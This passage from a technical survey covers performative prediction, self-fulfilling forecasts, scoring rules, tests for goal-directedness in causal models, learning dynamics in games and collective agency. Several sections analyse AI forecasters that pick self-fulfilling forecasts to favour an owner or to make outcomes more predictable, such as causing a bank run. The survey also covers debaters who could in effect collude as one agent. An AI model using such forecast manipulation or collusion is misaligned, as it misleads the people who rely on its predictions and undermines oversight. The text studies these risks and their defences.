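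- If 1 − q = 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and q = 1/2 is consistent.

The program must receive only the oracle's answer, not the probability behind it. If the oracle returned the probability itself, a program could output 1 whenever that value was below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and no value would be correct.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all such questions at once. The proof uses a generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to rules that allow a set of values instead of a single one. A strict oracle's answer jumps from no to yes at the threshold. Allowing any mixture of the two at a tie fills the gap between them, and the theorem then guarantees a consistent assignment of answers.

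Agents can use the oracle to compare the expected utilities of their actions, even when the environment contains other agents doing the same. These agents use causal decision theory and always play a Nash equilibrium, so two copies in the prisoner's dilemma would defect.

The theorem doesn't determine which consistent answers the oracle gives. A program that outputs whatever the oracle predicts can output 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, and a different oracle exists for each. In games, every Nash equilibrium has an oracle that produces it, so picking an oracle amounts to picking an equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that a program can approximate some reflective oracles, but not all, by revising its answers until they stop changing. It also notes that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard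 to justify. Two players with different oracles could each make self-consistent predictions and still be wrong about each other.

### Retraining until the forecast holds

Forecasts that influence what they predict are common outside thought experiments. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Deploying a model θ produces a distribution of data, D(θ). The model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower error on D(θ). It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is evaluated on the distribution it produces.

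The obvious way to look for a stable model is to deploy one, collect the resulting data, retrain, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a unique stable model under three conditions:

- The error is strongly convex in the model, with constant γ. Roughly, the error curve bends upward at a rate of at least γ everywhere.
- The slope of the error changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data.
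- A change of one unit in the model shifts the data by at most ε, and ε < γ/β.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. When the model predicts a single number and the loss is squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The forecasting heater at gain 0.5 has ε = 0.5. If the forecaster always forecasts the last temperature it saw, its forecasts approach 10 degrees, as the room's temperature did with a thermometer. At gain 2, ε is 2, and the forecasts move away from the correct forecast of 15 degrees, although someone who solved the equation could announce that forecast immediately.

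Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the event is certain if the forecast is below 0.5 and impossible otherwise, so no forecast is stable and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* still gives the same three conditions and no guarantee without them.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may not exist or may be computationally hard to find, and instead defines approximate stability for random mixtures of models. In the example, a forecaster could publish 0.49 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The event then happens half the time, and the average squared error is about 0.255. The best single forecast for those data is 0.5, with an error of 0.25, so the mixture is nearly stable. Randomness makes a solution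 possible here, much as it does for the reflective oracle.

### When two forecasts would both come true

Let the event be a run on a bank. If the published forecast is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.1. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, many withdraw their money and the probability is 0.9.

| Forecast | Probability of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
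| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Both 0.1 and 0.9 are fixed points with the same expected error, and every other forecast has a higher one. The forecaster therefore can't choose between them on accuracy alone, but the choice makes a large difference to the bank.

Something still has to determine the choice. It could be an accident of training, since a forecaster that starts at 0.3 and retrains goes to 0.1, while one that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.9. The system's history then selects the forecast, just as the final temperature of the two joined rooms depends on where they started. The choice could also depend on who gains from a run. A forecaster that favours somebody who has bet against the bank can publish 0.9 every time without losing any accuracy. Each forecast is honest in the sense that it matches what the forecaster believes will happen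 once the forecast is public. An auditor who compares the forecasts with the outcomes will find that runs follow 90% of the 0.9 forecasts, as they should.

So a system that only makes predictions, and makes them accurately, can still pursue a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a purely predictive "Scientist AI" as a safer alternative to AI agents, but warns that such a system might in effect be free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies.

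Maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't distinguish a forecaster that always publishes 0.9 because it prefers a run from one that does so only because its training started at 0.6. Both get the maximum score for the goal "a run happens" because, like the switch stuck on one option, they never change their output.

An experiment suggests that forecasts do influence people's behaviour, though less than in the example. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants repeatedly faced an AI's predictions in a task like Newcomb's problem. The prediction policy stayed fixed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants' behaviour changed. The increase came from cases where the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes. A forecaster's rising accuracy therefore doesn't show that the forecaster has learned.

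### Scoring the forecaster

A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting its true beliefs. Such rules can be based on the squared error or on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most of the theory assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, an assumption McCarthy stated in 1956. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper rules can reward manipulation when the forecast can affect the outcome.

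A forecaster can even earn a higher reward for an inaccurate forecast than for the only consistent one. Suppose a forecast p makes an event happen with probability 0.2 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.4, with an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 0 is wrong, because the event still happens 20% of the time, but its expected squared error is only 0.20. The forecaster does better with 0 because it makes the event less likely, and so easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, where a unique fixed point exists but doesn't get the best score.

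For events with two outcomes, they also construct rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, if the forecast's influence is bounded. Such rules must penalize a given error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, which makes them impractical for paying people and for training AI models. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule gives this guarantee. Even the rules that work for two outcomes always favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point.

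Ordinary scoring rules give the best expected score to whichever fixed point makes the outcome most predictable. If an alarming forecast made the bank run 99% likely instead of 90%, the fixed points would be 0.1 and 0.99, with expected squared errors of 0.09 and about 0.01. A forecaster that cared only about its score would predict 0.99 and so cause the run. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an extreme version of this worry, that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

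Hudson describes several ways a model trained on past data might learn to steer the future. The model might search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition between models might favour those whose forecasts make the world more predictable. Or a model trained only on historical data might generalize to steering outcomes once it has learned that it can influence them.

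One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action that the reader might take. The forecasts then cannot affect the outcome of a given action, but they can still affect which action the reader picks. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and the reader takes the action with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster expects a logarithmic score of −0.69. If the forecaster instead claims that the first action succeeds with probability 0.2, the reader takes the second, whose outcome is more predictable, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56.

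Hudson's solution uses two or more forecasters and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the reader toward a predictable action then raises all the forecasters' scores equally, so none of them gains an advantage from it. Hudson proves that, if the reader uses a suitable decision rule, the reader takes the best action and all the forecasters report honestly about it. In a toy environment, training on this objective also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

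The proof treats the other forecasts as fixed, which is questionable for copies. Two exact copies always submit the same forecast, so each scores zero whatever that forecast is. If they reasoned like the cooperating twins, they would see no advantage in being honest.

### Taking the choice away

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider procedures that never compare fixed points. Retraining is one such procedure, because each round takes the latest data as given and only adjusts the forecast to fit it. The starting point still affects the result, but the procedure does not select that result for its consequences.

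Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, would have the forecaster report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. Readers may act on the whole set or on any part of it. Let f(C′) be the probability of the event if they act on C′. Heitzig requires that

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C },

so that every way of using the answer leads to a probability inside it, and every probability inside it can come about in this way. The empty subset counts too, and f of the empty set is the probability of the event if the forecaster declines to answer. A larger set can only add possible reactions, and by a theorem of Knaster and Tarski this is enough to guarantee a smallest solution.

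For the bank, suppose that a run has probability 0.3 if there is no forecast, and restrict the answers to intervals. The calculation starts with 0.3. Depositors who believe that forecast stay calm, which lowers the probability to 0.1 and extends the interval to 0.1–0.3. Every forecast in that range leads back to 0.1, so the interval stops growing and 0.1–0.3 is the answer. If the probability without a forecast were 0.6, the answer would be 0.6–0.9. The answer therefore depends on what would happen without a forecast, not on a choice by the forecaster. Heitzig also gives a more even-handed rule that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but here it yields 0.1–0.9, which gives depositors very little information.

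Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, keep single forecasts but separate estimating probabilities from choosing which forecast to publish. Their predictor estimates how likely the event would be if a given forecast were published. This has a definite answer for each forecast, 0.1 for a forecast of 0.1 and 0.9 for a forecast of 0.9. A separate program then chooses between the consistent forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which has the lower predicted risk of harm.

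Both designs depend on honest estimates of what would happen if unpublished forecasts were published. Heitzig lists this as an open question, because outcomes test only the report that the forecaster actually made. A predictor could exaggerate the danger of one option and so influence the result of a rule that gives the predictor no formal choice.

### Would an adaptation test notice?

The simplest way to apply the test from *Discovering Agents* to a forecaster is to change how depositors react to forecasts and see whether the forecast changes. But any accurate forecaster has to respond to such a change. If depositors stopped reading forecasts and the probability of a run were always 0.3, the right forecast would be 0.3. The test would therefore detect the pursuit of accuracy, which the forecaster's designers wanted.

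A better test leaves the depositors' reactions alone, so that 0.1 and 0.9 remain the consistent forecasts, and changes something that matters only to a forecaster with a further goal. For example, the experimenter could change who profits from a run:

| Forecaster | Owner profits from a run | Owner profits if there is no run |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained from a start of 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Retrained from a start of 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
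| Selects for the owner's profit | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Only the last forecaster responds. To check that it responds for the sake of the profit, the experimenter could let a coin toss decide what the owner earns, whether or not there is a run. A forecaster that responds for the profit should then treat the two versions the same. In the mechanised graph, the arrow from the profit mechanism to the forecasting rule is terminal, which makes the forecast a decision and the profit a utility. To test for a preference for predictable outcomes, the experimenter can similarly raise the upper fixed point from 0.9 to 0.99 and check whether a forecaster that used to publish 0.1 switches to the higher one.

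The experimenter has to guess what preferences the forecaster might have, since a test that varies the owner's profit won't reveal a preference about anything else. The forecaster also needs a way to learn of the change. If its weights are frozen and nothing in its input shows who profits, the experimenter would have to repeat the training under both conditions.

Bengio and colleagues state a related requirement that covers all such preferences at once. They consider every relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, including swaps between equally probable fixed points. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answer to a question stays the same under every such relabelling of the events in the question. They present this as a specification rather than a practical test of a finished system, because showing a violation requires finding a relabelling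 that preserves the logic of the whole world.

Neither approach detects every forecaster that does harm through the prediction it selects. A forecaster that learned in training to always publish the highest consistent number would pass the adaptation test, because its answers would be the same whoever profited. It would still cause a run whenever it had the choice.

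## From a learning process to a timeless model of an agent

The mechanised SCMs behind the adaptation test contain only the final decision rules, not the learning that produces them. Ånestrand's master's thesis, *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2024), starts with a step-by-step model of the learning process and derives a timeless model from it.

### Events that change a rule

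A dynamic Bayesian network describes a process in discrete steps by giving the probabilities for the first step and for each later step given the one before it. Ånestrand adds a mechanism variable for each ordinary (object-level) variable, as in a mechanised SCM, but also allows what mechanised SCMs rule out: update edges from object-level variables to mechanism variables. An update edge from a reward to a policy means that the reward at one step changes how the system acts from the next step on.

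An update edge must represent an event's lasting effect on a mechanism. If the event matters only for the next step, the modeller must draw an ordinary arrow between events instead. A mechanism with no incoming update edge stays constant. The modeller could still treat a changing policy as another object-level variable. Ånestrand regards an update edge as a way to mark a mechanism as a possible decision rule.

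### A learner with three variables

In the thesis's main example, a learner sees A, chooses B and receives C as a reward. All three are 0 or 1. In each step:

- A equals the previous B with probability p, and otherwise the opposite.
- The learner sets B to 1 with probability q₀ if A is 0, and with probability q₁ if A is 1.
- If A is 0, then C is 0 with probability 0.5, equals B with probability r, and is the opposite of B with probability 0.5 − r.
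- If A is 1, then C repeats its previous value with probability 0.5, equals B with probability 0.5 − r, and is the opposite of B with probability r.

The numbers q₀ and q₁ make up the decision rule. Both start at 0.5, and after each step the learner changes the one it has just used by

0.05 (2C − 1)(2B − 1).

The learner becomes 5 percentage points more likely to make the same choice the next time it sees the same A if C was 1, and 5 points less likely if C was 0. Once q₀ or q₁ reaches 0 or 1, it stays there.

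Suppose r = 0.4. When A is 0, choosing B = 1 gives a reward 40% of the time, compared with 10% for B = 0. When A is 1, B = 0 is better by the same 30 percentage points. The best rule for the immediate reward is therefore B = 1 − A. This holds for any r above 0.25, while below 0.25 the best rule is B = A. At 0.25, the choice of B makes no difference to C.

### Seeing A and setting A

Once the learner has settled on B = 1 − A, the rest of the system runs with fixed probabilities. If p = 0.2, A changes with probability 0.2 in each step, whatever its value, so in the long run it equals 1 in half of the steps. This long-run distribution is stationary, meaning that the probabilities stay the same from one step to the next.

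How often is C equal to 1 when A is 1? Call this probability x. The previous A was also 1 with probability 0.8, in which case the previous C was 1 with probability x. Otherwise the previous A was 0, and the previous C was 1 with probability 0.4. So

x = 0.5 (0.8x + 0.2 × 0.4) + 0.4,

which gives x = 0.733.

Now suppose somebody sets A to 1 in a single step. This doesn't change the past, so the previous C was 1 with its ordinary long-run probability, (0.733 + 0.4)/2 = 0.567. The probability that C is 1 is then 0.5 × 0.567 + 0.4 = 0.683. The two answers differ because seeing A = 1, unlike setting it, is evidence that A was also 1 in the previous step, which makes it more likely that the previous C was 1.

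This creates a problem for a timeless model, which Ånestrand calls a temporally abstracted model. It begins at some step T after learning has finished and leaves out everything earlier. Without the past, A can be connected to C only through A's effects, so seeing A = 1 and setting A to 1 would have to give the same probability, and either 0.733 or 0.683 would be wrong.

Ånestrand's solution is a hidden common cause, E, which stands for whatever in the missing past affected both A and C. E is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and A copies it unless someone intervenes. E also determines how likely it is that the previous C was 1:

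| E | Previous C was 1 | C is 1 now, if A is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.467 | 0.633 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.733 |

If we observe A = 1, we know that E is 1, so the answer is 0.733. If we instead set A to 1, we learn nothing about E, so the answer is the average of the two rows, 0.683. E is not part of the physical system. The model needs this variable because it leaves out the previous step, and would need it even if nothing in the system were learning.

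### Stationarity relations

The timeless model leaves some mechanisms open and lists the values they can have. A stationarity relation does this for one mechanism, given the values of others, much as the rationality relations in causal games list the rules an agent might choose. Together the relations must meet three requirements:

1. The distribution of A, B and C at step T is stationary.
2. The decision rule no longer changes.
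3. The events at step T depend on each other in the same way as the events at later steps, apart from their dependence on E.

A combination of values that satisfies all the relations is a stationary outcome. There can be several, so a question about the model has a set of answers. The model is timeless only in the sense that T can be any step late enough for learning to have finished; steps T, T + 1 and so on still follow each other in order. When the learner optimises only for the reward in the current step, Ånestrand can reduce the model to step T alone, which makes it look much like the mechanised graphs of Kenton and colleagues.

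As with the heaters, it matters whether someone intervenes before or after the system settles. Suppose r falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If this happens before learning, the learner settles on B = A, and C is 1 in 51% of steps. If it happens afterwards, the learner keeps its old rule, and C is 1 in only 14% of steps. The timeless model can represent the first case by changing r, and the second by changing r while holding the rule fixed.

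Ånestrand remarks that an agent should start adapting again if its environment changes. The learner in the example can't, because it has frozen its rule. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' conclusion that for a frozen policy, the agent is the training process.

### How rare are the bad outcomes?

The thesis assumes that the learner finds the best rule and ignores what it describes as a small probability of ending with a worse one. One can calculate this probability for q₀. In a step where A is 0, the expected change in q₀ is

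0.05 (2r − q₀).

At r = 0.4, this pulls q₀ toward 0.8, not 1. Chance fluctuations then carry it to 1, where the learner freezes it. Without the freezing, q₀ would wander around 0.8 forever, so in this example q₀ converges only because a line in the program stops the learning.

Fluctuations can also carry q₀ to 0, where the learner makes the wrong choice forever. Starting from q₀ = 0.5, this happens in about 1 in 55,000 runs when r is 0.4, but in about 1 in 41 when r is 0.3. At r = 0.25, q₀ is equally likely to reach either end, though neither choice is then wrong. The failure is therefore rare only when r is well away from 0.25.

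A frozen wrong rule still meets the general requirement that the rule no longer changes. Ånestrand's relation for B excludes it by requiring the rule with the highest expected C. The relation therefore includes an assumption about how well the learner learns, which the update edges alone don't justify. The thesis suggests attaching probabilities to the stationary outcomes as a future extension, which would solve this.

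### When the rule and the environment fix each other

In most cases, p and r determine which rule the learner settles on, and the rule determines how A behaves. An exception occurs when r is above 0.25 and p is 0, so that A is always the opposite of the previous B.

Suppose q₀ reaches 1 first. Whenever A is 0, B is then 1, and the next A is 0 again. The learner never sees A = 1 after that, so q₁ stays wherever it was. If q₁ reaches 0 first, A gets stuck at 1 instead, and q₀ stops changing. With r = 0.4, the rewards are very different:

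| Part of the rule that settles first | A from then on | Steps with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q₀, at 1 | 0 | 40% |
| q₁, at 0 | 1 | 80% |

A learner stuck in the first row could double its reward by choosing B = 0 from then on. It never learns this, because it credits each choice only with the reward in the same step.

In the timeless model, the settled part of the decision rule determines the value of A, and the value of A determines which part of the rule could settle, so neither comes first. A copies E, so the mechanism of E fixes how often A is 1. Ånestrand draws this mutual dependence as two arrows, one from the decision rule to the mechanism of E and one back. The mirror-image case, with r below 0.25 and p equal to 1, works the same way.

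The original process has no such circle. Early chance events lead to one outcome or the other, so the system's history serves as the selection rule, as it did for the two joined rooms. The two-way arrows appear when the modeller removes that history. I think this is the most useful result of the thesis, because it shows how a process in which every cause precedes its effect can lead to a model with a cycle between a policy and its environment.

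### When does the model contain an agent?

In the example, Ånestrand interprets B as a decision and C as its utility, because the update makes a choice more likely if it came with a reward. The adaptation test supports this, since raising r from 0.1 to 0.4 before learning switches the rule from B = A to B = 1 − A. If a coin toss decided C instead, q₀ would end at 0 or 1 equally often for any r.

Update edges alone don't show that a system is an agent. A mechanism may converge to the same value in every environment, in which case no arrow leads into it in the timeless model, even though update edges led into it during the process. It may also converge to different values in different environments without optimizing anything. In both cases a temporally abstracted model exists, but Ånestrand would not call any of its variables a decision.

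Sometimes a goal exists but no variable in the system represents it. The thesis's example with two learners is an actor-critic algorithm, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each state. Both learn from the same error,

δ = R + γ v(S′) − v(S),

where R is the reward, v the critic's estimate, S and S′ the states before and after the action, and γ a discount on later rewards. Updates to the actor favour actions with a high δ, while updates to the critic push δ toward zero. Ånestrand marks δ as the utility of both, though strictly the critic's utility would have to be something like −δ². An analyst can add such a variable to the model, but Ånestrand notes that it makes no sense to intervene on its mechanism, because the analyst chose it. This is awkward for the test of Kenton and colleagues, which identifies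 a utility by changing its mechanism.

The number of agents can also depend on the modeller's choices. If a system has two learners, the modeller can treat both policies as mechanisms, or treat one policy as an object-level variable, which makes it part of the other learner's environment. Only the second description includes outcomes in which one learner settles and the other doesn't. Ånestrand concludes that finding every possible agent requires trying every way of dividing the variables into mechanisms and object-level variables.

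### Other ways to include learning

Later papers model the learning process in less detail or do not aim for a timeless model. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, the mechanisms have their own cyclic model, and each solution of that model gives an ordinary SCM for the events. The cyclic model describes which policies could result but not the process that leads to them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) represents training as a single function that takes an untrained agent and a dataset and returns a trained agent. An agent here maps possible environments to policies, so it already includes how the policy would differ in another environment. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) keeps time in the model. In each period an agent intervenes on some variables, sees part of the effect, and revises its beliefs about the structural equations.

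*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a method for systems that are only approximately settled, using the program that places advertisements on the search engine Bing. Changing the program affects which ads people click, and advertisers then change their bids, which can take weeks. Bottou and colleagues assume that the operator changes the program's settings so slowly that the advertisers are always at equilibrium. Data from this equilibrium then show how a very small change of settings would move it. Similarly, in the heated room at gain 0.5, the temperature rises by a third of a degree for each degree on the dial. The method works only for small changes, but it doesn't require a model of how the advertisers learn.

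### Systems that never settle

Ånestrand's framework requires variables with finitely many values, discrete time steps, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. (Ånestrand expects that it can be extended to continuous variables.) The framework's most restrictive assumption is that the rule converges. The thesis gives no method for checking this, and leaves the conditions for convergence to later work.

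The environment can keep changing as long as the learner's rule stays fixed. If p is 1 and r is 0.4, the settled learner makes A alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The distribution in which A is 1 half the time is still stationary, so the model allows this case. Ånestrand offers an optional condition that excludes such cases by requiring the system to approach the distribution from its starting point.

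A rule that keeps changing a little can count as approximately settled. If it keeps changing a lot, Ånestrand would treat it as an object-level variable, which makes the system part of the environment rather than an agent. Ånestrand applies this to a person who constantly changes their mind, and admits that it "might feel unfair to the person in question". Memory causes a different problem because what a person remembers keeps growing and has no stationary distribution, even if their rule for using those memories hardly changes over their life.

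When several learners adapt to each other, failure to settle is common. In a game that the economist James Jordan introduced in 1993, three players each show heads (H) or tails (T). The first wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. If they all start with heads and the dissatisfied player switches each time, they go through

HHH → HHT → HTT → TTT → TTH → THH → HHH

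and begin again. In the only equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, report that two standard models of learning lead to the six-step cycle instead. In fictitious play, each player responds to the others' past choices, and in the replicator dynamic, choices that do better than average become more frequent.

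They prove that a cycle is stable under both fictitious play and the replicator dynamic whenever no player can gain by leaving it, as in this game, and they give an efficient test for other cycles. Any cycle that is stable under one model is also stable under the other, so its stability doesn't depend on which of the two describes how the players learn.

Stationarity relations describe this game poorly. Under the replicator dynamic, three players who toss fair coins never change their rules, so this outcome satisfies the relations. But nearly any other starting point leads away from it, and the cycle that the players reach doesn't satisfy the relations. The cycle is also better for the players, since two of the three are satisfied at every stage, whereas with fair coins each is satisfied only half the time. Biggar and Papadimitriou support a proposal to treat the stable results of learning,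 including cycles, as the outcome of a game. A timeless model could adopt this proposal by listing whole cycles as outcomes, though each cycle would still contain an order of events.

With two changing quantities, a continuous process that stays within bounds approaches either resting points or cycles. With three or more, it can be chaotic, which is worse than cycling. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) cites a theorem by Charles Conley that every such system, even a chaotic one, approaches sets that are arbitrarily close to cycles.

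Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, prove that in some games no continuous, deterministic learning rule can reliably reach the resting points. In their example, two players with opposed interests each choose three numbers between 0 and 1. The local equilibria, where neither player can gain to first order by a small change, form a closed loop of six edges plus one separate point. No continuous, deterministic rule in this game can leave every equilibrium in place and also make the full set stable and attracting from every starting point.

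This is because one can gradually shrink the loop to a point within the space of all joint choices. Applying the learning rule many times to every stage of the shrinking would leave the original loop in place, because its points are equilibria, and bring all the later stages very close to the equilibria. The loop would then shrink to a point inside a thin tube around it, which is impossible. The theorem doesn't cover random or discontinuous rules, or rules that target one chosen equilibrium, so it doesn't apply to Ånestrand's randomly updating learner.

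In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define a class of problems in which all the best agents keep learning forever. *Position* (2026) argues that reinforcement learners in practical use should also keep learning, rather than be retrained in separate rounds. This conflicts with Ånestrand's requirement, which would exclude the systems that adapt best in a changing world.

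Whether a system has stopped learning depends on the set of policies used to describe it. Abel and colleagues treat a learner as switching between fixed policies from a chosen set. It stops learning once it behaves like one of those policies forever. A device that alternates between 0 and 1 never stops learning if the set contains only "always 0" and "always 1". If the set also contains "do the opposite of last time", the device behaves like that policy from the start, so it has already stopped learning.

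A related paper, *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023), avoids choosing such a set. It considers learners with finite memory and counts the internal states needed to produce all of a learner's possible future behaviour. The learner's behaviour has converged when this number can't fall any further. For the learner that adapts B, the number falls from several hundred (one for each combination of A, q₀ and q₁ that can still matter) to two (one for each value of A). The alternating device needs two states from the start, so it counts as converged while it alternates. But the number of states is a whole number that never rises, so every learner with finite memory eventually converges in this sense. The definition therefore can't separate learners that settle on a rule from those that keep changing it. Under the paper's other definition, a learner's performance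 has converged when it changes only if the learner's internal state changes.

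## Games as cyclic causal models, and groups that act as one agent

Learners that adapt to each other may never settle, as in Jordan's three-player game. When they do settle, a modeller can leave out the learning and describe only the policies that are consistent with each other. Two papers from 2026 treat games this way. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* asks when several agents count as one. Dadgostari and Nazemi ask how an intervention changes a game's equilibrium, and how much an observer can learn about a game from equilibrium data.

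### Rational responses in every context

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* represents a game's mechanisms as a cyclic SCM without noise, in which each mechanism is a function of the others. Each solution of this SCM sets the parameters of an acyclic model of events, so a game with three solutions gives three probability distributions.

One of the paper's examples is a version of the couple's game. Going to the opera together is worth 2 to the first partner and 1 to the second, going to football together is worth 1 and 2, and going separately is worth 0 to both. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second partner choose opera. The first partner prefers opera if y is above 1/3, and the second prefers it if x is above 2/3. Three pairs of policies are consistent: both always choose opera, both always choose football, or x = 2/3 and y = 1/3.

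The third pair depends on how the partners break ties. When y is 1/3, every x is equally good for the first partner. Causal games use relations, which allow all the tied options, but here a function has to return one. The third pair is a solution only if the functions return 2/3 and 1/3 at the ties. If both partners chose opera whenever they were indifferent, only the first two pairs would remain. In matching pennies, where the only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins, a similar rule for ties would leave no solution.

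The paper defines an agent relative to a utility function U and a concept of rationality R. A mechanism S is an agent if its value is a rational response to every possible setting c of the other mechanisms:

F_S(c) ∈ R_S(c) for every c.

Here F_S is the function that determines S, and R_S(c) is the set of rational policies given c, as in causal games. The condition covers settings that never occur in equilibrium, so it is much stronger than requiring the agent to do well in practice.

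Here, utility is a function of events, not a separate variable in the graph. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles as possible and another wants as few as possible. If their utilities were separate variables, they would be linked by logic instead of cause and effect, and nobody could intervene on the mechanism of one independently of the other.

A constant utility function makes every mechanism an agent, so a non-trivial agent must also behave differently in at least two contexts. This requirement excludes the thin wall and the heaters with fixed rules, but it still allows constant utility functions. The mouse whose sore paw makes it turn right more often is therefore a non-trivial agent, even though the change in its policy serves no purpose. Kenton and colleagues rule out such cases with their second condition for terminal arrows. A simple fix would be to require two contexts with no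 best response in common, which is impossible if utility is constant.

### When a group counts as one agent

To treat a group as one agent, the paper compares a detailed model of the members with a coarser model of the group. The modeller specifies which detailed variables each coarse variable stands for, how to translate their values (a function τ), and how to translate interventions on their mechanisms (a function ω). The coarse model is a valid abstraction if it makes no difference whether one translates before or after solving. For every intervention y that has a translation,

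outcomes of the detailed model under y, translated by τ = outcomes of the coarse model under ω(y).

Each side is a set of distributions, with one distribution for each solution. In a strong abstraction, every setting of the coarse mechanisms must also correspond to some intervention on the detailed mechanisms. The members form a collective agent if the coarse model represents all their decisions with a single variable whose mechanism is an agent.

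The members don't need to share a goal. Take the two firms that sell at a price of a − q₁ − q₂, where a has been 12 so far, and define

φ = a(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

The derivative of φ with respect to q₁ is a − 2q₁ − q₂, which is also the derivative of firm 1's profit with respect to q₁. The same holds for firm 2 and q₂. A single agent that chose both quantities to maximize φ would therefore choose a/3 for each (4 when a is 12), as the firms do. For interventions on demand, the pair is a collective agent with utility φ. Economists call φ a potential, and they call a game that has one a potential game.

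Neither firm cares about φ, and φ isn't their combined profit. At 4 and 4 they earn 32 together, while 3 and 3 would earn them 36. This is a harmless example of the worry behind *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, that simple AI systems might inadvertently form a larger agent whose goals differ from every member's.

Conversely, a shared goal is not enough to make a group act as one agent. In the paper's example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, gets 1 if both choose 0, and gets nothing otherwise. As separate agents, they have two equilibria, (1, 1) and (0, 0), because neither gains by being the only one to switch from (0, 0). A single agent choosing for both would always choose (1, 1). The detailed model has two solutions and the coarse model has one, so the abstraction fails.

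Under what the paper calls first mover rationality, each agent instead assumes that the other will respond to its choice. Both then choose 1, and the pair behaves like a single agent. If two joint choices tie for best, the agents also need a common way to break the tie. Whether a group is a collective agent therefore depends on how its members reason as well as on what they want.

### A limit on emergence

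*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* argues informally that a system can have agency that emerges from interactions among much simpler agents, people and their environment. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* proves a first result about when this cannot happen. Call a mechanism independent if it keeps the same value whatever the other mechanisms are. Suppose that

1. the coarse model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one,
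2. all the detailed mechanisms behind a coarse mechanism are independent, and
3. the coarse model preserves every distinction between values of the coarse variable's direct causes.

Then the coarse mechanism is not a non-trivial agent. The detailed mechanisms never change, so the members always respond to their direct causes in the same way, and by condition 3 the translation preserves this.

Condition 3 matters because a mechanism can appear to adapt when the model leaves out detail. Suppose a heater always adds 10 degrees when it is 0°C outside and 5 degrees when it is 5°C outside, but the coarse model records both temperatures as "cold". In a harsh winter, when 80% of the cold days are at 0°C, the heater adds 9 degrees on an average cold day. In a mild winter, when 80% are at 5°C, it adds 6. In the coarse model, the heater's rule therefore depends on the climate, even though the heater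 works the same way in both winters.

The paper suggests using such results for AI safety methods that depend on rivalry, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate could fail if the debaters in effect became one agent with a different aim. The proposition would rule this out only for the narrow class of debaters whose policies never respond to anything. Language models that change strategy in response to their context belong to this class only if we treat their fixed weights, rather than their current strategy, as the mechanism.

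### The actor and the critic

Neither part of the actor-critic algorithm pursues the reward directly. In the paper's one-step version, the actor chooses action 0 or 1, which influences a state, which in turn influences a reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is minus its squared error. Neither has an incentive to influence the state according to a standard graphical test, yet the algorithm as a whole seems to have one. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that one could also describe the two as a single agent, but they didn't explain why.

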